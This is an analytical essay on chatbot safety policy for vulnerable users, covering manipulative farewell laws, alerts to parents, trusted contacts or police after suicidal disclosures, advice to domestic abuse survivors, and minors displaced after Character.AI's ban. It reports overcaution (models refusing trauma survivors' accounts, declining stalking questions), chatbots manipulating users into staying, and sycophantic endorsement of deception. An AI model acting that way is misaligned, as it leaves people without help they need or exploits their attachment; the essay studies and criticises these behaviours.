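Washington and California both regulate manipulative conduct by chatbots, though only towards minors. Axios' *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots* (2026) reports that companies in Washington must prevent manipulative tactics that deepen a minor's emotional attachment. An engrossed version of the bill from the Washington State Legislature lists these tactics, which include simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end a conversation, cut down on use or delete an account.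 In California, Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to keep chatbots from discouraging a child from taking breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often.

Neither text clearly covers a hint such as "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." It doesn't simulate distress, and a lawyer could argue that it doesn't discourage a break. A better rule would require the chatbot to accept a goodbye, with an exception for safety. If a user says goodbye after talking about dying, the chatbot should ask whether they are safe.

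A ban on manipulative farewells restricts users much less than a time limit does. It stops the company from interfering once a user has decided to leave. Anyone who wants to talk for another three hours still can, whereas a two-hour limit would prevent it. Mistakes about age also matter less, because an adult treated as a child loses only the chatbot's pleas to stay. There is therefore little reason to confine the rule to minors, especially since the participants whom Jessie's tactics held back were all adults. Oduro similarly complains that the state laws in general put few constraints on chatbot design beyond their special protections for minors.

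Some adults may want a jealous or clingy character, as people do in novels, and a law could let them ask for one. The companies' objection that conduct is hard to define is stronger for other items on the lists. Adam's Law also covers "excessive praise" and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. An operator worried about breaking the second rule could train its chatbot to respond coldly whenever a child is upset, which would be another form of over-refusal.

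Rules against manipulation face a dilemma because warmth can foster attachment. Kirk and colleagues increased attachment just by making a model seek a relationship more actively. A rule against warmth would take away much of what users come for, so restricting a company's design can restrict its users almost as much as a time limit would. Manipulation during farewells is easier to regulate because the user has said they want to leave. Compliance is also easy to check, since a state attorney general could repeat De Freitas and colleagues' audit with a few hundred scripted goodbyes.

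## Deciding whether to tell parents, trusted contacts or the police

A referral leaves it to the user to contact somebody, and most users never do. Notifying someone on the user's behalf takes that decision away from them. It can bring a worried friend or a police officer to their door, and some people keep quiet about suicidal thoughts because they fear a visit from the police.

### What Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT

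Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT on her laptop, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Much of it was about recipes and cover letters, but she had also used a prompt from Reddit to turn ChatGPT into a therapist called Harry. She told Harry about her suicidal thoughts, which her human therapist did not know about.

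In *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter's ChatGPT Log*, Hepburn interviewed the journalist Laura Reiley, who said her daughter Sophie had told ChatGPT when she intended to kill herself. ChatGPT told Sophie to seek professional help, suggested a safety plan and gave her the number for the 988 crisis line, but it could not tell anyone else. Reiley thinks a human therapist who heard what Sophie said would have had to act.

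Sophie's parents had one warning, in December 2024, when she phoned them from West Virginia and said she had considered taking her life. They drove there at once to fetch her, and she persuaded them that it had been a passing thought. With an alert from ChatGPT, they could have known earlier, and after the phone call they would have had a reason to doubt her reassurances. It is impossible to know whether an alert would have saved her, since she was already living with her parents and seeing a therapist and doctors.

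Reiley believes that without the chatbot, Sophie would have shown more of her distress to people who could help. But in a *New York Times* essay quoted in Tangermann's *Woman Kills Herself After Talking to OpenAI's AI Therapist*, she suggests that Sophie may have kept her darkest thoughts from her human therapist because she feared being committed to a hospital. If so, she might also have hidden them from a chatbot that could alert others. Reiley told Hepburn that many people confide in AI because "it does not have the power to rat them out".

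### What the companies do now

OpenAI has built one notification system for teenagers and another for adults. *Introducing parental controls* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the first, which works only if a parent and a teenager have both agreed to link their accounts. When software detects possible self-harm, a small team reviews the situation. If the team sees signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone alert, unless the parent has opted out. The company accepts that it will sometimes alarm parents for no reason and thinks this is better than staying silent. A teenager can unlink the account, but OpenAI then tells the parent.

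The system for adults, Trusted Contact, started in May 2026. A user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If the software flags a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then decide whether to message the contact. OpenAI tries to finish this review in under an hour, according to its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

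| | Parental alert | Trusted Contact | Police referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Teenagers with a linked account | Adults who have named a contact | Any user |
| What triggers it | Signs of acute distress | Talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
| Whose agreement it needs | The teenager's and the parent's, when they link accounts | The user's and the contact's | Nobody's |
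| What OpenAI shares | What the parent needs to protect the teenager | The general reason, with no transcript | User data needed to prevent the harm |

The last column covers violence. OpenAI's rule on this drew attention after a mass shooting in Canada. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the account of a person who went on to kill eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. It had considered telling the police but saw no credible and imminent planning. After the shooting, OpenAI's vice president for global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had made its criteria more flexible several months earlier. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before OpenAI will refer them to the police. She wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account under the new criteria, and promised to keep strengthening them and to set up a direct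 point of contact with the Canadian police. Chief executive Sam Altman later apologised for not alerting the police, DW reported.

In August 2025 OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, and its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), from April, still describes police referrals only for harm to others. For users at risk of self-harm, the company relies on crisis resources, parental alerts and, since May, trusted contacts. But when it launched parental controls, it said it was working out when to contact emergency services, for example if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and no parent answered. Under its policy on law enforcement requests, OpenAI (2025) may also disclose user data in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury to "a person", which could presumably be the user.

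Anthropic mostly leaves the next step to the user. Besides its banner with helplines, it offers a digital safety plan and tells people in immediate danger to contact emergency services themselves. Since July 2026, its privacy policy has also let the company share conversations with the police on its own initiative and without a court order, if it has a "good faith belief" that this is justified, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8* (2026). The change applies to individual subscribers and free users but not to business accounts.

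A clause like that allows disclosure but doesn't commit the company to it, so someone deciding whether to tell Claude or ChatGPT that they want to die can't work out whether the police might come. Both companies could fix this by publishing a plain rule for self-harm, including when they would call the emergency services.

### How therapists and crisis lines handle the same decision

American therapists' "duty to protect" comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case about a patient who killed somebody else. Two years later, in *Bellah v. Greenson*, a California appeals court refused to extend it into a duty to warn the parents of a suicidal patient. A therapist who does nothing can still be liable for negligence, and federal privacy law lets therapists break confidentiality to prevent a serious and imminent threat. So Reiley is right that a therapist would have had to respond to a stated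 plan, but the therapist would not necessarily have had to call her. A therapist can ask more questions, see the patient again the next day, or agree on a safety plan, while a company with only a transcript and an email address can do much less.

Crisis lines have quite different rules. Counsellors at 988 are supposed to work with the caller and use the least invasive option, sending emergency services without consent only as a last resort, when the risk is imminent. The service has said that fewer than 2% of its calls involve emergency services, and some of those callers agree to it. The share is much higher among callers in the most danger. In a 2016 study, Madelyn Gould and colleagues looked at 491 calls to 988's predecessor in which the counsellor had judged the caller to be at imminent risk. Counsellors sent help without the caller's cooperation in about a quarter of these calls, and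 got the caller to take part in keeping themselves safe in about three-quarters.

Samaritans, the British and Irish helpline, gives more weight to the caller's decision. Its volunteers normally call an ambulance only if the caller agrees or can no longer make decisions, with exceptions including protecting children. Trans Lifeline, an American peer support line for transgender people, goes further and does not call the police or an ambulance without the caller's consent, largely because its callers have reason to fear the consequences.

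No published study seems to have compared deaths among callers to helplines with different rules on intervening without consent. Such a study would be hard to do, because people who fear the police probably avoid helplines that might call them. Respectable services still disagree about these interventions after decades of practice, so a chatbot company that declines to call the police is not obviously negligent.

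Gould's result also suggests that being able to talk to the person matters a great deal. A 988 counsellor can spend forty minutes trying to win the caller's cooperation before sending anyone, whereas OpenAI's reviewers assess a conversation that the user has been having with a language model. A company that dispatched the police based on a transcript would skip the step that makes dispatch unnecessary for most of 988's highest-risk callers.

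### When help arrives by force

The best evidence on compulsory treatment comes from *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), by Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy. It uses records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a doctor evaluates each person brought in for possible commitment to hospital. Some doctors commit people much more readily than others, and which doctor a person sees is close to chance, so two similar people can get different outcomes. This helps separate the effect of commitment from the fact that people who are committed are usually more unwell than those who are not.

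The comparison covers people whom some doctors would commit and others would send home. For them, hospitalisation more than doubled the probability of dying by suicide or overdose in the next three months, and nearly doubled the probability of being charged with a violent crime. Emanuel and colleagues found evidence that hospitalisation disrupted people's earnings and housing, which may partly explain these increases.

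This result has limits. It comes from one county, and it does not apply to people in such clear danger that every doctor would commit them. Those people may well benefit from commitment. Deaths by overdose also include accidents. Finally, the people in the study had reached an evaluation by other routes, whereas a chatbot would add people whom nobody around them had yet thought to bring in. Some of them would be in grave danger, as Sophie Rottenberg was. But most flags are false alarms, so many would be borderline cases at best, and commitment looked harmful for borderline cases.

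In the United States, the first person to arrive is often a police officer. According to the *Washington Post*'s database of fatal police shootings, roughly one in five of the people killed since 2015 had shown signs of mental illness. Many of these encounters weren't welfare checks (visits to see whether someone is safe). The risk of death per check is probably small, but it can't be calculated because there is no national count of checks. Police visits can also cause other harm, as OpenAI seems to recognise. In *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, Edelson, the law firm that represents Adam Raine's parents, quotes the company's concern that officers who turned up unannounced could cause a young person "distress". Edelson cites this as a criticism of OpenAI. The concern is a poor excuse for not calling the police about a planned murder, but it is a much better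 reason when the user is the only person in danger.

Fear of intervention affects many more people than intervention does. Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber's 2020 study covered 66 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy percent said one reason was fear of practical consequences outside therapy, above all involuntary hospitalisation, and many believed that admitting even mild thoughts would lead to it. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if that threat were reduced. The study included only people who had concealed their thoughts, so it can't show how common concealment is. But its findings are consistent with the disabled woman's wariness of 988 in Tang and colleagues' interviews.

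These clients often feared a hospitalisation that would not have happened. A therapist can explain what would and wouldn't lead to hospitalisation before the client says anything risky, and a chatbot can likewise explain when it would notify someone. Vague rules are likely to frighten people with passive suicidal ideation, whom no company intends to report.

### What to decide before sending an alert

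Reiley wants a stated suicide plan to trigger a report. She told RTÉ that a mechanism should alert the authorities when someone says they are going to kill themselves next Tuesday. This rule relies on what the user has said, so no one has to predict who will attempt suicide. Few users state a date, so reviewers could look at each case properly. However, users would soon learn to leave the date out. A lower threshold would catch some of them but bring many more false alarms.

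The right threshold also depends on who gets the alert. A false alarm to a friend causes some embarrassment and perhaps a good conversation, whereas a false alarm to the police can get the user handcuffed. Friends and parents know the user and can keep checking on them for weeks, but they are untrained and may be asleep when the alert arrives. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* includes a sample message telling the contact that they are not responsible for keeping the user safe. This is kind, but few recipients would feel free of that responsibility. A parent is the natural contact for a teenager, unless the teenager is afraid of that parent.

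Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR she would prefer a trained person to join the conversation and ask what is going on. If the user agreed, this would bring in a human without telling the family. It would require many counsellors, but fewer than reviewing every flag would, because ChatGPT could first ask flagged users whether they wanted to talk to one.

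Human review prevents many mistaken alerts, and sending an alert without it is hard to defend. But review means that a stranger reads what may be the most private thing the user has ever written, and it delays the alert. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reported at launch that alerts were likely to reach parents hours after the conversation. Even the one-hour target for trusted contacts is too slow for somebody who has already started an attempt. OpenAI therefore tells users that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service.

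OpenAI commits to warning users before it alerts their trusted contact. If ChatGPT has not warned the user, no reviewer will read the conversation for this purpose and the contact will not be notified. A warned user who means to die may close the app, or reassure the contact before the message arrives. But a warning also lets the user phone the contact themselves, which is better than any alert, and lets a novelist explain that the suicide note belongs to a character. Other users can speak more candidly because they know that nobody is being told unless they have seen a warning. Secret alerts would catch some people who would evade help if warned, but after the first few became public, every user would have to wonder whether their own conversations were being reported.

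### Consent in advance

Dworkin mentions the argument that people would agree beforehand to short interventions in case they became depressed. With Trusted Contact, nobody has to guess whether users would agree, because they are asked. They decide while well, choose the person and know what the message will say. Because they have consented, an alert sent on these terms mostly avoids the charge of paternalism, even if they resent it at the time. Arthur Evans, the head of the American Psychological Association, made much the same point when he praised the feature for preserving people's "choice and autonomy".

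People who have been suicidal seem to want the option of a trusted contact. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, whose organisation runs peer support groups for them, held focus groups on chatbots in 2026. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), she says participants liked the idea of setting up a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. They already knew from experience that other people's company helps, so they may be unusually willing to name a contact.

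ChatGPT users can delete their Trusted Contact at any time, including during a crisis, so the feature does not hold them to their earlier decision. A stricter version could let users choose, when signing up, to have any deletion take effect only after a day or two. This would protect people who know that they push others away when they are ill. The delay should never be the default, since someone may urgently need to remove a contact who has turned out to be dangerous.

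The larger problem is that the feature covers only people who opt in beforehand. The NPR reporter, a regular ChatGPT user, had never seen it mentioned in the app, and neither had a colleague who opened a new account. When the colleague asked about it, ChatGPT's voice mode first suggested that she was thinking of another app. The feature doesn't work in voice mode, and it isn't available on workplace or university accounts. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up a contact when a user is typing about suicidal thoughts. At that point the contact still has to accept an invitation, and Wilcox points out that a declined invitation could hurt. The company says adoption has been good but has given no figures.

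Some people would not name a trusted contact even if they knew they could. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. Someone who thinks this way would see naming a contact as burdening one more person. Others have nobody to name. A user who wants to avoid an alert can also open a second account.

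Sophie Rottenberg would probably not have named a trusted contact in November 2024, when she was hiding her thoughts from everyone close to her. She might have done so earlier, when she was using ChatGPT for recipes and the question would have seemed routine. Wilcox thinks it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. OpenAI could do this by asking every adult once, when they open an account, to name a contact or decline. Declining would take a few seconds. This would not reach everyone who needs the feature, but people would be asked while they still had little reason to refuse.

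## Making safeguards work for people who live with an abuser

An alert to a parent or a trusted contact helps only if that person means the user well. If the user lives with an abuser, the abuser may be the one who gets the alert, overhears the call to a crisis line or reads the chat history. Some of these users are also suicidal, since domestic violence is associated with depression and suicidal thoughts.

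### Why people in abusive homes use chatbots

Someone sitting next to an abusive partner can't phone a hotline but may be able to type. Domestic violence services expanded their text and web-chat hotlines for this reason, especially after the Covid-19 lockdowns shut many people in with their abusers. A chatbot is also silent, and it needs no appointment. Specialist help is scarce. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, say they know of only three clinics in the United States for people whose partners use technology against them. Some survivors can't visit any service because their partner controls where they go.

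Some people haven't decided yet whether what is happening to them is abuse. That uncertainty, along with fear and shame, keeps people away from services. A chatbot lets them describe an incident and ask whether it is normal without telling anyone they know.

The first response to someone who discloses abuse can matter a great deal. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites interviews with 21 women who had experienced domestic abuse. Some had chosen when to tell a friend or relative, while others told someone without planning to, for example after that person noticed something was wrong and asked. The paper also cites other research in which women stopped seeking help after a doctor responded dismissively.

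In *Introducing a Chatbot to Support Victim-Survivors of Domestic Abuse*, Lombard and colleagues (2025) report that women survivors also worried about safety and privacy. The researchers conclude that such a chatbot could help, but could do harm if it replaced investment in ending abuse.

### How good the advice is

The most detailed test, by Prakash and colleagues, covers technology-facilitated abuse, which is the use of phones, shared accounts, trackers and similar tools to monitor, harass or control a partner. They sampled 193 questions from Reddit, Quora and earlier research. Of these, 139 were questions a survivor might ask, and the other 54 looked as if they might come from abusers.

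They put the questions to two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two specialised chatbots, Ruth and Aimee. Ruth, which the US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends, runs on a Claude model, and Aimee runs on a GPT model. Two researchers then checked 268 answers to survivors' questions against guidance from organisations that support survivors.

The researchers found 81% of the answers ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and 60% lacked a critical safety warning. The paper also gives a figure of 86%, which presumably includes answers whose only fault was a missing warning. The general-purpose models did this badly even though the researchers had instructed them to act as an advocate who puts the survivor's safety first. All four chatbots recommended VPNs, which hide a user's internet address, as protection against spyware already on the phone. They also advised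 securing the Wi-Fi against a partner who lived in the same house. Eighty-eight answers didn't warn the survivor against tipping off the abuser before collecting evidence, and 80 didn't mention that a change could make the abuser escalate.

The researchers' standard was strict and counted an answer as incomplete if it left out something important. Most answers were at least partly complete. But the specialised chatbots did no better overall than the general ones. The researchers rated 74% of Aimee's answers unsafe, compared with 54% of GPT-4o's.

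Prakash and colleagues also asked 114 survivors to rate how easily they could act on the answers. Most felt at least somewhat confident, but the survivors' comments mentioned fear of escalation 72 times. One participant said that getting her own phone plan would be hard because her spouse paid the bills and would want to know why she needed it. Another 71 comments described answers as overwhelming, and 41 of those were about Ruth, which answered one question with 692 words. The survivors found Aimee's advice the easiest to follow, although the researchers rated it unsafe most often. A company that judged its chatbot by user ratings could easily miss unsafe advice.

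Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (Tabassum, Dandekar et al., 2026) reports a test from September 2025 in which GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two specialised chatbots, Ruth and HopeChat, answered 50 questions from a Reddit forum on stalking. It classed 19.6% of the answers as damaging, meaning that the advice could increase the danger or destroy evidence. For example, Claude, GPT-5 and Ruth suggested unblocking an abuser on Facebook to recover old messages, without considering the risk of renewed contact. Web pages and Reddit threads weren't clearly better, since 17.3% of the relevant pages and 13.3% of the relevant threads also contained damaging advice.

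Later models do well on average. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security. The mean score was 82%, but 14% of answers scored below 65%, and the most serious failures came in situations such as domestic violence. One model told a user who was hiding their location from an abuser to visit a shop in disguise, because "abusers rarely go to stores midday". Many of the questions were about scams or lost passwords, so the average may overstate how well the models help people facing abuse.

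### Recognising abuse in the first place

Few people announce that their partner is abusing them. Peart and colleagues worked with three community mental health support workers to script conversations in which a user asks for everyday help and drops five hints of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. When all five hints came in one message, four of the six models tested (Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5) met the support workers' standard in 26% to 59% of conversations. When the hints were spread over 21 messages, those four met it in only 3% to 6%, while Claude Opus 5 still met it in 87% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 59%.

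These percentages combine the three problems, though the four weaker models also responded less strongly to scattered hints in the domestic abuse scenarios alone. The scale gives higher scores to firmer responses, such as telling the user to call a service, but doesn't measure whether the user could safely make the call.

The user's gender can also affect whether a chatbot identifies abuse. In *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026) took 475 Reddit posts about relationships and changed only the genders. OpenAI's model identified partner violence in 16.2% of posts when a woman described a man's behaviour, compared with 12.2% when a man described a woman's. For Grok 3 the figures were 19.7% and 16.4%, but for Gemini 3 and Llama 4 the difference was less than one percentage point. Nobody had established which posts described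 abuse, so the lower figures could in principle be the more accurate ones. The Gemini results for two women and for two men are also identical on all ten measures, which looks like a copying error. Still, a chatbot should give the same answer to the same story whatever the genders, and a man whose girlfriend hits him already has reason to expect that he won't be believed.

### When a filter blocks the story

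A safeguard against violent content can stop a survivor from describing violence. The best measurement of this comes from research rather than survivors' own chats. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) tested whether models could identify themes in interviews with survivors of gun violence. The models refused 44% of the requests on average, mostly because they classified the survivors' experiences as too graphic. Explicit language and African American English also often led to refusals. The researchers had explained why they were asking, which a frightened person at home may not think to do.

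Some people have also complained directly. In *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, a developer describes a tool that turned rape survivors' accounts into reports for the police, lawyers or therapists, and says a change to Gemini broke it. In an older thread on OpenAI's forum, *Clarifying Content Policy on Discussing Personal Experiences*, a user who wanted help with trauma says they got emails threatening a ban. These posts show that people run into the problem, but not how often current chatbots cause it.

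*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.1, when asked about its own policy, answered that it refuses any request that depicts or describes sexual violence, with no exceptions. That rule would cover a rape survivor's account, although a model's description of its policy is weak evidence of what it does.

Tabassum and colleagues found two more examples. HopeChat declined questions about stalking and harassment that did not explicitly mention domestic violence, which excludes people who don't yet use that term for their situation. When a user asked about hidden cameras or trackers, Claude first suggested that feeling watched might reflect a mental health condition, and only then addressed the safety concern. Applying a mental health safeguard wrongly is particularly bad in this situation because abusers often tell their victims that they are imagining things.

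HopeChat's caution seemed to reduce the number of unsafe recommendations. But more than half of its answers contained no substantive technical guidance, so survivors would have had to look for it elsewhere.

### When a call or an alert reaches the abuser

The case against stock referrals rests mostly on people's living situations. When a chatbot tells a woman to call a hotline, she may be unable to speak freely because she is in a two-room flat with the man she wants to talk about. The growth of text hotlines shows that this obstacle is real. None of the tests above measured how often chatbots offer only a phone number to someone who can't use it, or what happens when a partner overhears the call.

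The case that alerts are dangerous also still rests on argument. Suppose a 15-year-old tells ChatGPT that he wants to die because his father beats him. If his account is linked to his father's, the father could learn from a self-harm alert that his son has been confiding in somebody. If the son unlinks the account, OpenAI notifies the father of that too. A gay or transgender teenager whose parents don't know faces a related risk. Even if the alert doesn't mention sexuality or gender, a worried parent will ask what is wrong and may demand to see the phone.

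In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) explain why safety systems handle abused children badly. They examined 17 sets of safety categories, including those that OpenAI, Google and Meta use, and found no category for a child who discloses that someone else is hurting them. The categories cover child abuse as something a model must not encourage or a user must not request. A classifier built on them can block a message about abuse, which is a bad response to a child who has just disclosed it.

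They also wrote five messages in the indirect way that children tend to disclose abuse and sent them to six consumer chatbots in August 2026. In one, a child asking for homework help mentions violence at home. None of the 30 replies asked an open, non-leading question, as child-interviewing practice recommends. All six chatbots recognised the danger when a child said a friend was being abused and asked how to keep it secret. Five messages are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the pattern fits what Peart and colleagues found with scattered hints.

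A more sensitive detector could flag every child who complains that a parent yelled at them. Such complaints are common, and Egal and Taskin warn that flagging them all would burden child-protection services that already receive too many referrals. It would be much better for the chatbot to ask an open question first than to make a report.

### The risks of a chatbot that simply helps

Removing the safeguards would not solve any of this. Leaving can be the most dangerous moment in a violent relationship, and a chatbot that treats it as an ordinary break-up may give advice that provokes an attack. In *I'm Thinking of Ending Things*, Ungless and Sastry (2026) examined real conversations about ending relationships and found that the advice put people at risk, particularly those with violent partners.

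The conversation itself can also endanger a survivor. An abuser who knows her phone's passcode can read the chat, and spyware may copy it as she types. Safety Net (2025), a US project on technology and domestic violence, warns survivors that AI tools bring serious privacy and safety risks. The Nation (2025) warns that a court can order a company to hand over its records, and that a lawyer could use a survivor's first confused account of an assault to discredit her later testimony. Deleting the chat may not remove this danger.

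Abusers also use chatbots. Prakash and colleagues found that all four chatbots they studied could help people who seemed to be abusers, and that Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of these users' questions. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) asked six systems to write an abuser's justification of his behaviour. Four refused less than 1% of the time. The other two refused most requests, but complied more readily when the victim was a partner than a stranger. More refusal would be better here, since survivors don't need chatbots to write justifications for abusers.

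Safeguards are harder to design when an abuser may pose as a victim. On the stalking forum, Tabassum and colleagues identified 2,797 questions from victims about abusive uses of technology and 242 from people who seemed to want help with abuse. Refusing every question about tracking would therefore turn away almost twelve victims for each apparent abuser. The true ratio is uncertain, because software sorted the posts and would have counted a convincing impostor as a victim. A better rule would depend on what an answer would let someone do. A victim needs to know what to do about a tracker and rarely needs instructions for secretly putting one on someone else's phone.

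Some abusers turn to chatbots more for agreement than for information. *Weaponising AI*, an episode of the podcast 7am, describes people who enter intimate details about their partners into ChatGPT and use the resulting "performance reviews" to shame and control those partners. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. If a jealous man asks whether his girlfriend's late replies mean she is having an affair, a chatbot may confirm his suspicion.

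The chatbot has only one side of the story, so it should avoid judging the absent partner's character or motives. It can still say that hitting someone, reading their messages in secret or controlling their money is harmful. This gives victims a clear answer without giving a jealous partner a judgment he can use against his girlfriend.

### Designing for a phone that someone else may read

When a user hints at abuse, the chatbot should first ask whether it is safe to talk and whether anyone else looks at the phone or the account. It should keep the question short, because anyone who looks can read that too. If someone may be watching, the chatbot can suggest continuing on a device the abuser has never handled, such as a public library computer.

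The chatbot should also offer a silent way to reach a human. Listing a text line or web chat beside the phone number in every referral would add one sentence and wouldn't require the chatbot to detect abuse, so it would also help people whose abuse the chatbot missed.

Minors should be able to name an adult other than a parent, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, to receive alerts. The system should ask them privately whether telling a parent would put them in danger. If a parent had to approve the choice, an abusive parent could veto it. But if children could name anyone, an adult who is grooming a child could persuade the child to name him. Limiting the choice to school staff and child helplines would reduce that risk, though some children would then have nobody they trust on the list.

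A conversation about abuse should leave as little trace as possible. The user should be able to keep it out of the chat history, and it should produce no lock-screen previews or follow-up emails. A memory note that helps ChatGPT recognise danger next week could also reveal a disclosure to a partner who picks up the phone and asks ChatGPT what the user has been talking about. New York's limit on memory for minors, which can hinder suicide prevention, would protect some users here. The same law's ban on telling children to keep secrets could make them less safe if a court applied it to a chatbot that advised a child to hide a conversation from an abusive parent. The law should exempt such advice.

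The chatbot must not promise too much, since deleting a conversation doesn't remove spyware. It also shouldn't advise a user to delete the abuser's messages, which may be evidence. Tabassum and colleagues recommend giving advice in stages, with reversible steps first and a warning before any step the abuser might notice. Because survivors disliked long general preambles, Prakash and colleagues suggest putting each warning next to the advice it concerns, but they haven't tested this.

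*Resisting Humanization* (2026) describes a more cautious approach by Chayn, a nonprofit that supports survivors. In 2020 Chayn took its chatbot, Little Window, offline because many distressed users thought they were talking to a human, despite notices saying otherwise. Its newer tool, Survivor AI, only helps people request the removal of intimate images posted without their consent. It doesn't hold a conversation, so users have less reason to mistake it for a person. But it also can't help someone work out whether she is safe at home.

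### One conversation, handled two ways

Suppose a woman writes to a general-purpose assistant. Her husband knew she had visited her sister, although she hadn't told him. She asks whether she is being paranoid and how to get any tracker off her phone. She adds that some nights she would like to go to sleep and not wake up. Two years ago, when things were better, she named her husband as her trusted contact.

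Ordinary safeguards could fail her at every step. The assistant suggests that her worry may be a symptom of anxiety, tells her to reset the phone, and gives her a crisis line number. If it also treats her last remark as a sign of serious risk, a reviewer may alert her husband.

A better assistant first asks whether he can see the screen and whether she is in danger now. She replies that he is in the shower and that he usually goes through her phone on Sundays. The assistant tells her that her question is reasonable and that nobody should track her in secret, without claiming to know that he has. It advises her not to remove anything tonight, because he might notice and she might lose evidence. It suggests using her sister's phone to contact a domestic violence service by web chat, where an advocate can help her plan before she changes anything.

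The assistant then asks directly whether she is thinking of killing herself. She says no, she just wants it to stop. The assistant mentions that she can text 988 as well as call, and asks whether she would still want it to contact her husband. When she says no, it lets her remove him as a contact without notifying him. It offers to delete the conversation, warns her that this won't protect her from spyware, and asks whether she would like to work out what to say to her sister while she still has a few minutes.

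## Estimating how many users will move to less protected services

A safeguard protects people only while they use a service that has it. Someone who dislikes the safeguard, or whom it locks out, may move to a worse service. A law meant to protect lonely teenagers could send some of them to a website whose owner reads their messages. Opponents of restrictions often make this displacement argument, and it is sometimes right. Whether it holds for a particular rule depends on a few quantities, most of which nobody has measured.

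### The displacement argument as a formula

A restriction fails if enough of the people it tries to protect move somewhere worse. Its net effect is the harm avoided among those who stay or stop, minus the added harm among those who move. Let *m* be the share who move. Let *a* be the average harm avoided per person among those who stay under the safeguard or stop using chatbots, and *b* the average added harm per person among those who move. The net benefit per person is then

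(1 − *m*) × *a* − *m* × *b*

and the restriction breaks even when *m* = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

Suppose 1,000 teenagers use a companion chatbot and 10 of them would come to serious harm within a year (all figures here are invented). With the restriction, the rate falls to 4 in 1,000 among those who stay or stop, but rises to 25 in 1,000 among those who move, so *a* is 6 per 1,000 and *b* is 15 per 1,000. If 200 teenagers move, the restriction prevents 4.8 cases among the other 800 and adds 3 among the 200, a net reduction of 1.8 cases. If 400 move, it prevents 3.6 cases and adds 6, so it does more harm than good. The harms and benefits are equal when 6/21 of the teenagers, or about 29%, move.

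That share depends heavily on how bad the destination is.

| Serious harm at the destination, per 1,000 users | Added harm per 1,000 who move | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (same as before) | 0 | 100% |
| 12 | 2 | 75% |
| 25 | 15 | 29% |
| 64 | 54 | 10% |

The averages can mislead because the people who move are unlikely to be typical. If the 200 who move are the loneliest and most attached, the worse service might harm them twice as much as it would the average user. The restriction would then add 6 cases among them and prevent only 4.8 among everyone else, causing a net increase even though 80% of users did not move.

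People who stop may also lose something, which reduces *a*. *How do teens really use AI companions* (Blake, Velloso and Carter, 2026) analyses 2,236 posts that 13- to 17-year-olds wrote in Character.AI's official online community before the company banned minors. The teenagers used characters for comfort, to work through difficult relationships and to write long stories, one of them the length of three books. If stopping harms a teenager as much as it helps her, *a* is zero, and any displacement to a worse service makes the rule harmful.

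The formula also leaves out children who stay on a service by giving a false age. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used these products, although the most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13. Some of these children may have used a parent's account or a product made for children. But a 14-year-old who claims to be 20 gets the adult version of a chatbot and loses protection without switching services.

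### After Character.AI's ban

No published study seems to have measured what share of Character.AI's under-18 users moved to another service after the company ended open-ended chat for them in November 2025. There is good evidence that some did, and that other developers wanted them as users.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (June 2026) draws on a review of dozens of companion and roleplay platforms and interviews with four developers. The reporters found Reddit threads full of teenagers pleading for alternatives to Character.AI, and small developers advertising to them. One developer, whose core users were roughly 16 to 25, said, "People are leaving Character.AI. I'm totally trying to capitalise on it."

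One of these services told users that their conversations were private and encrypted, but its only developer could read all of them and did read some. It also emailed users who had been inactive for several days, as though their companion missed them. Many of the platforms only asked users to tick a box to confirm their age. One popular character was looking for a "perfect suicide partner".

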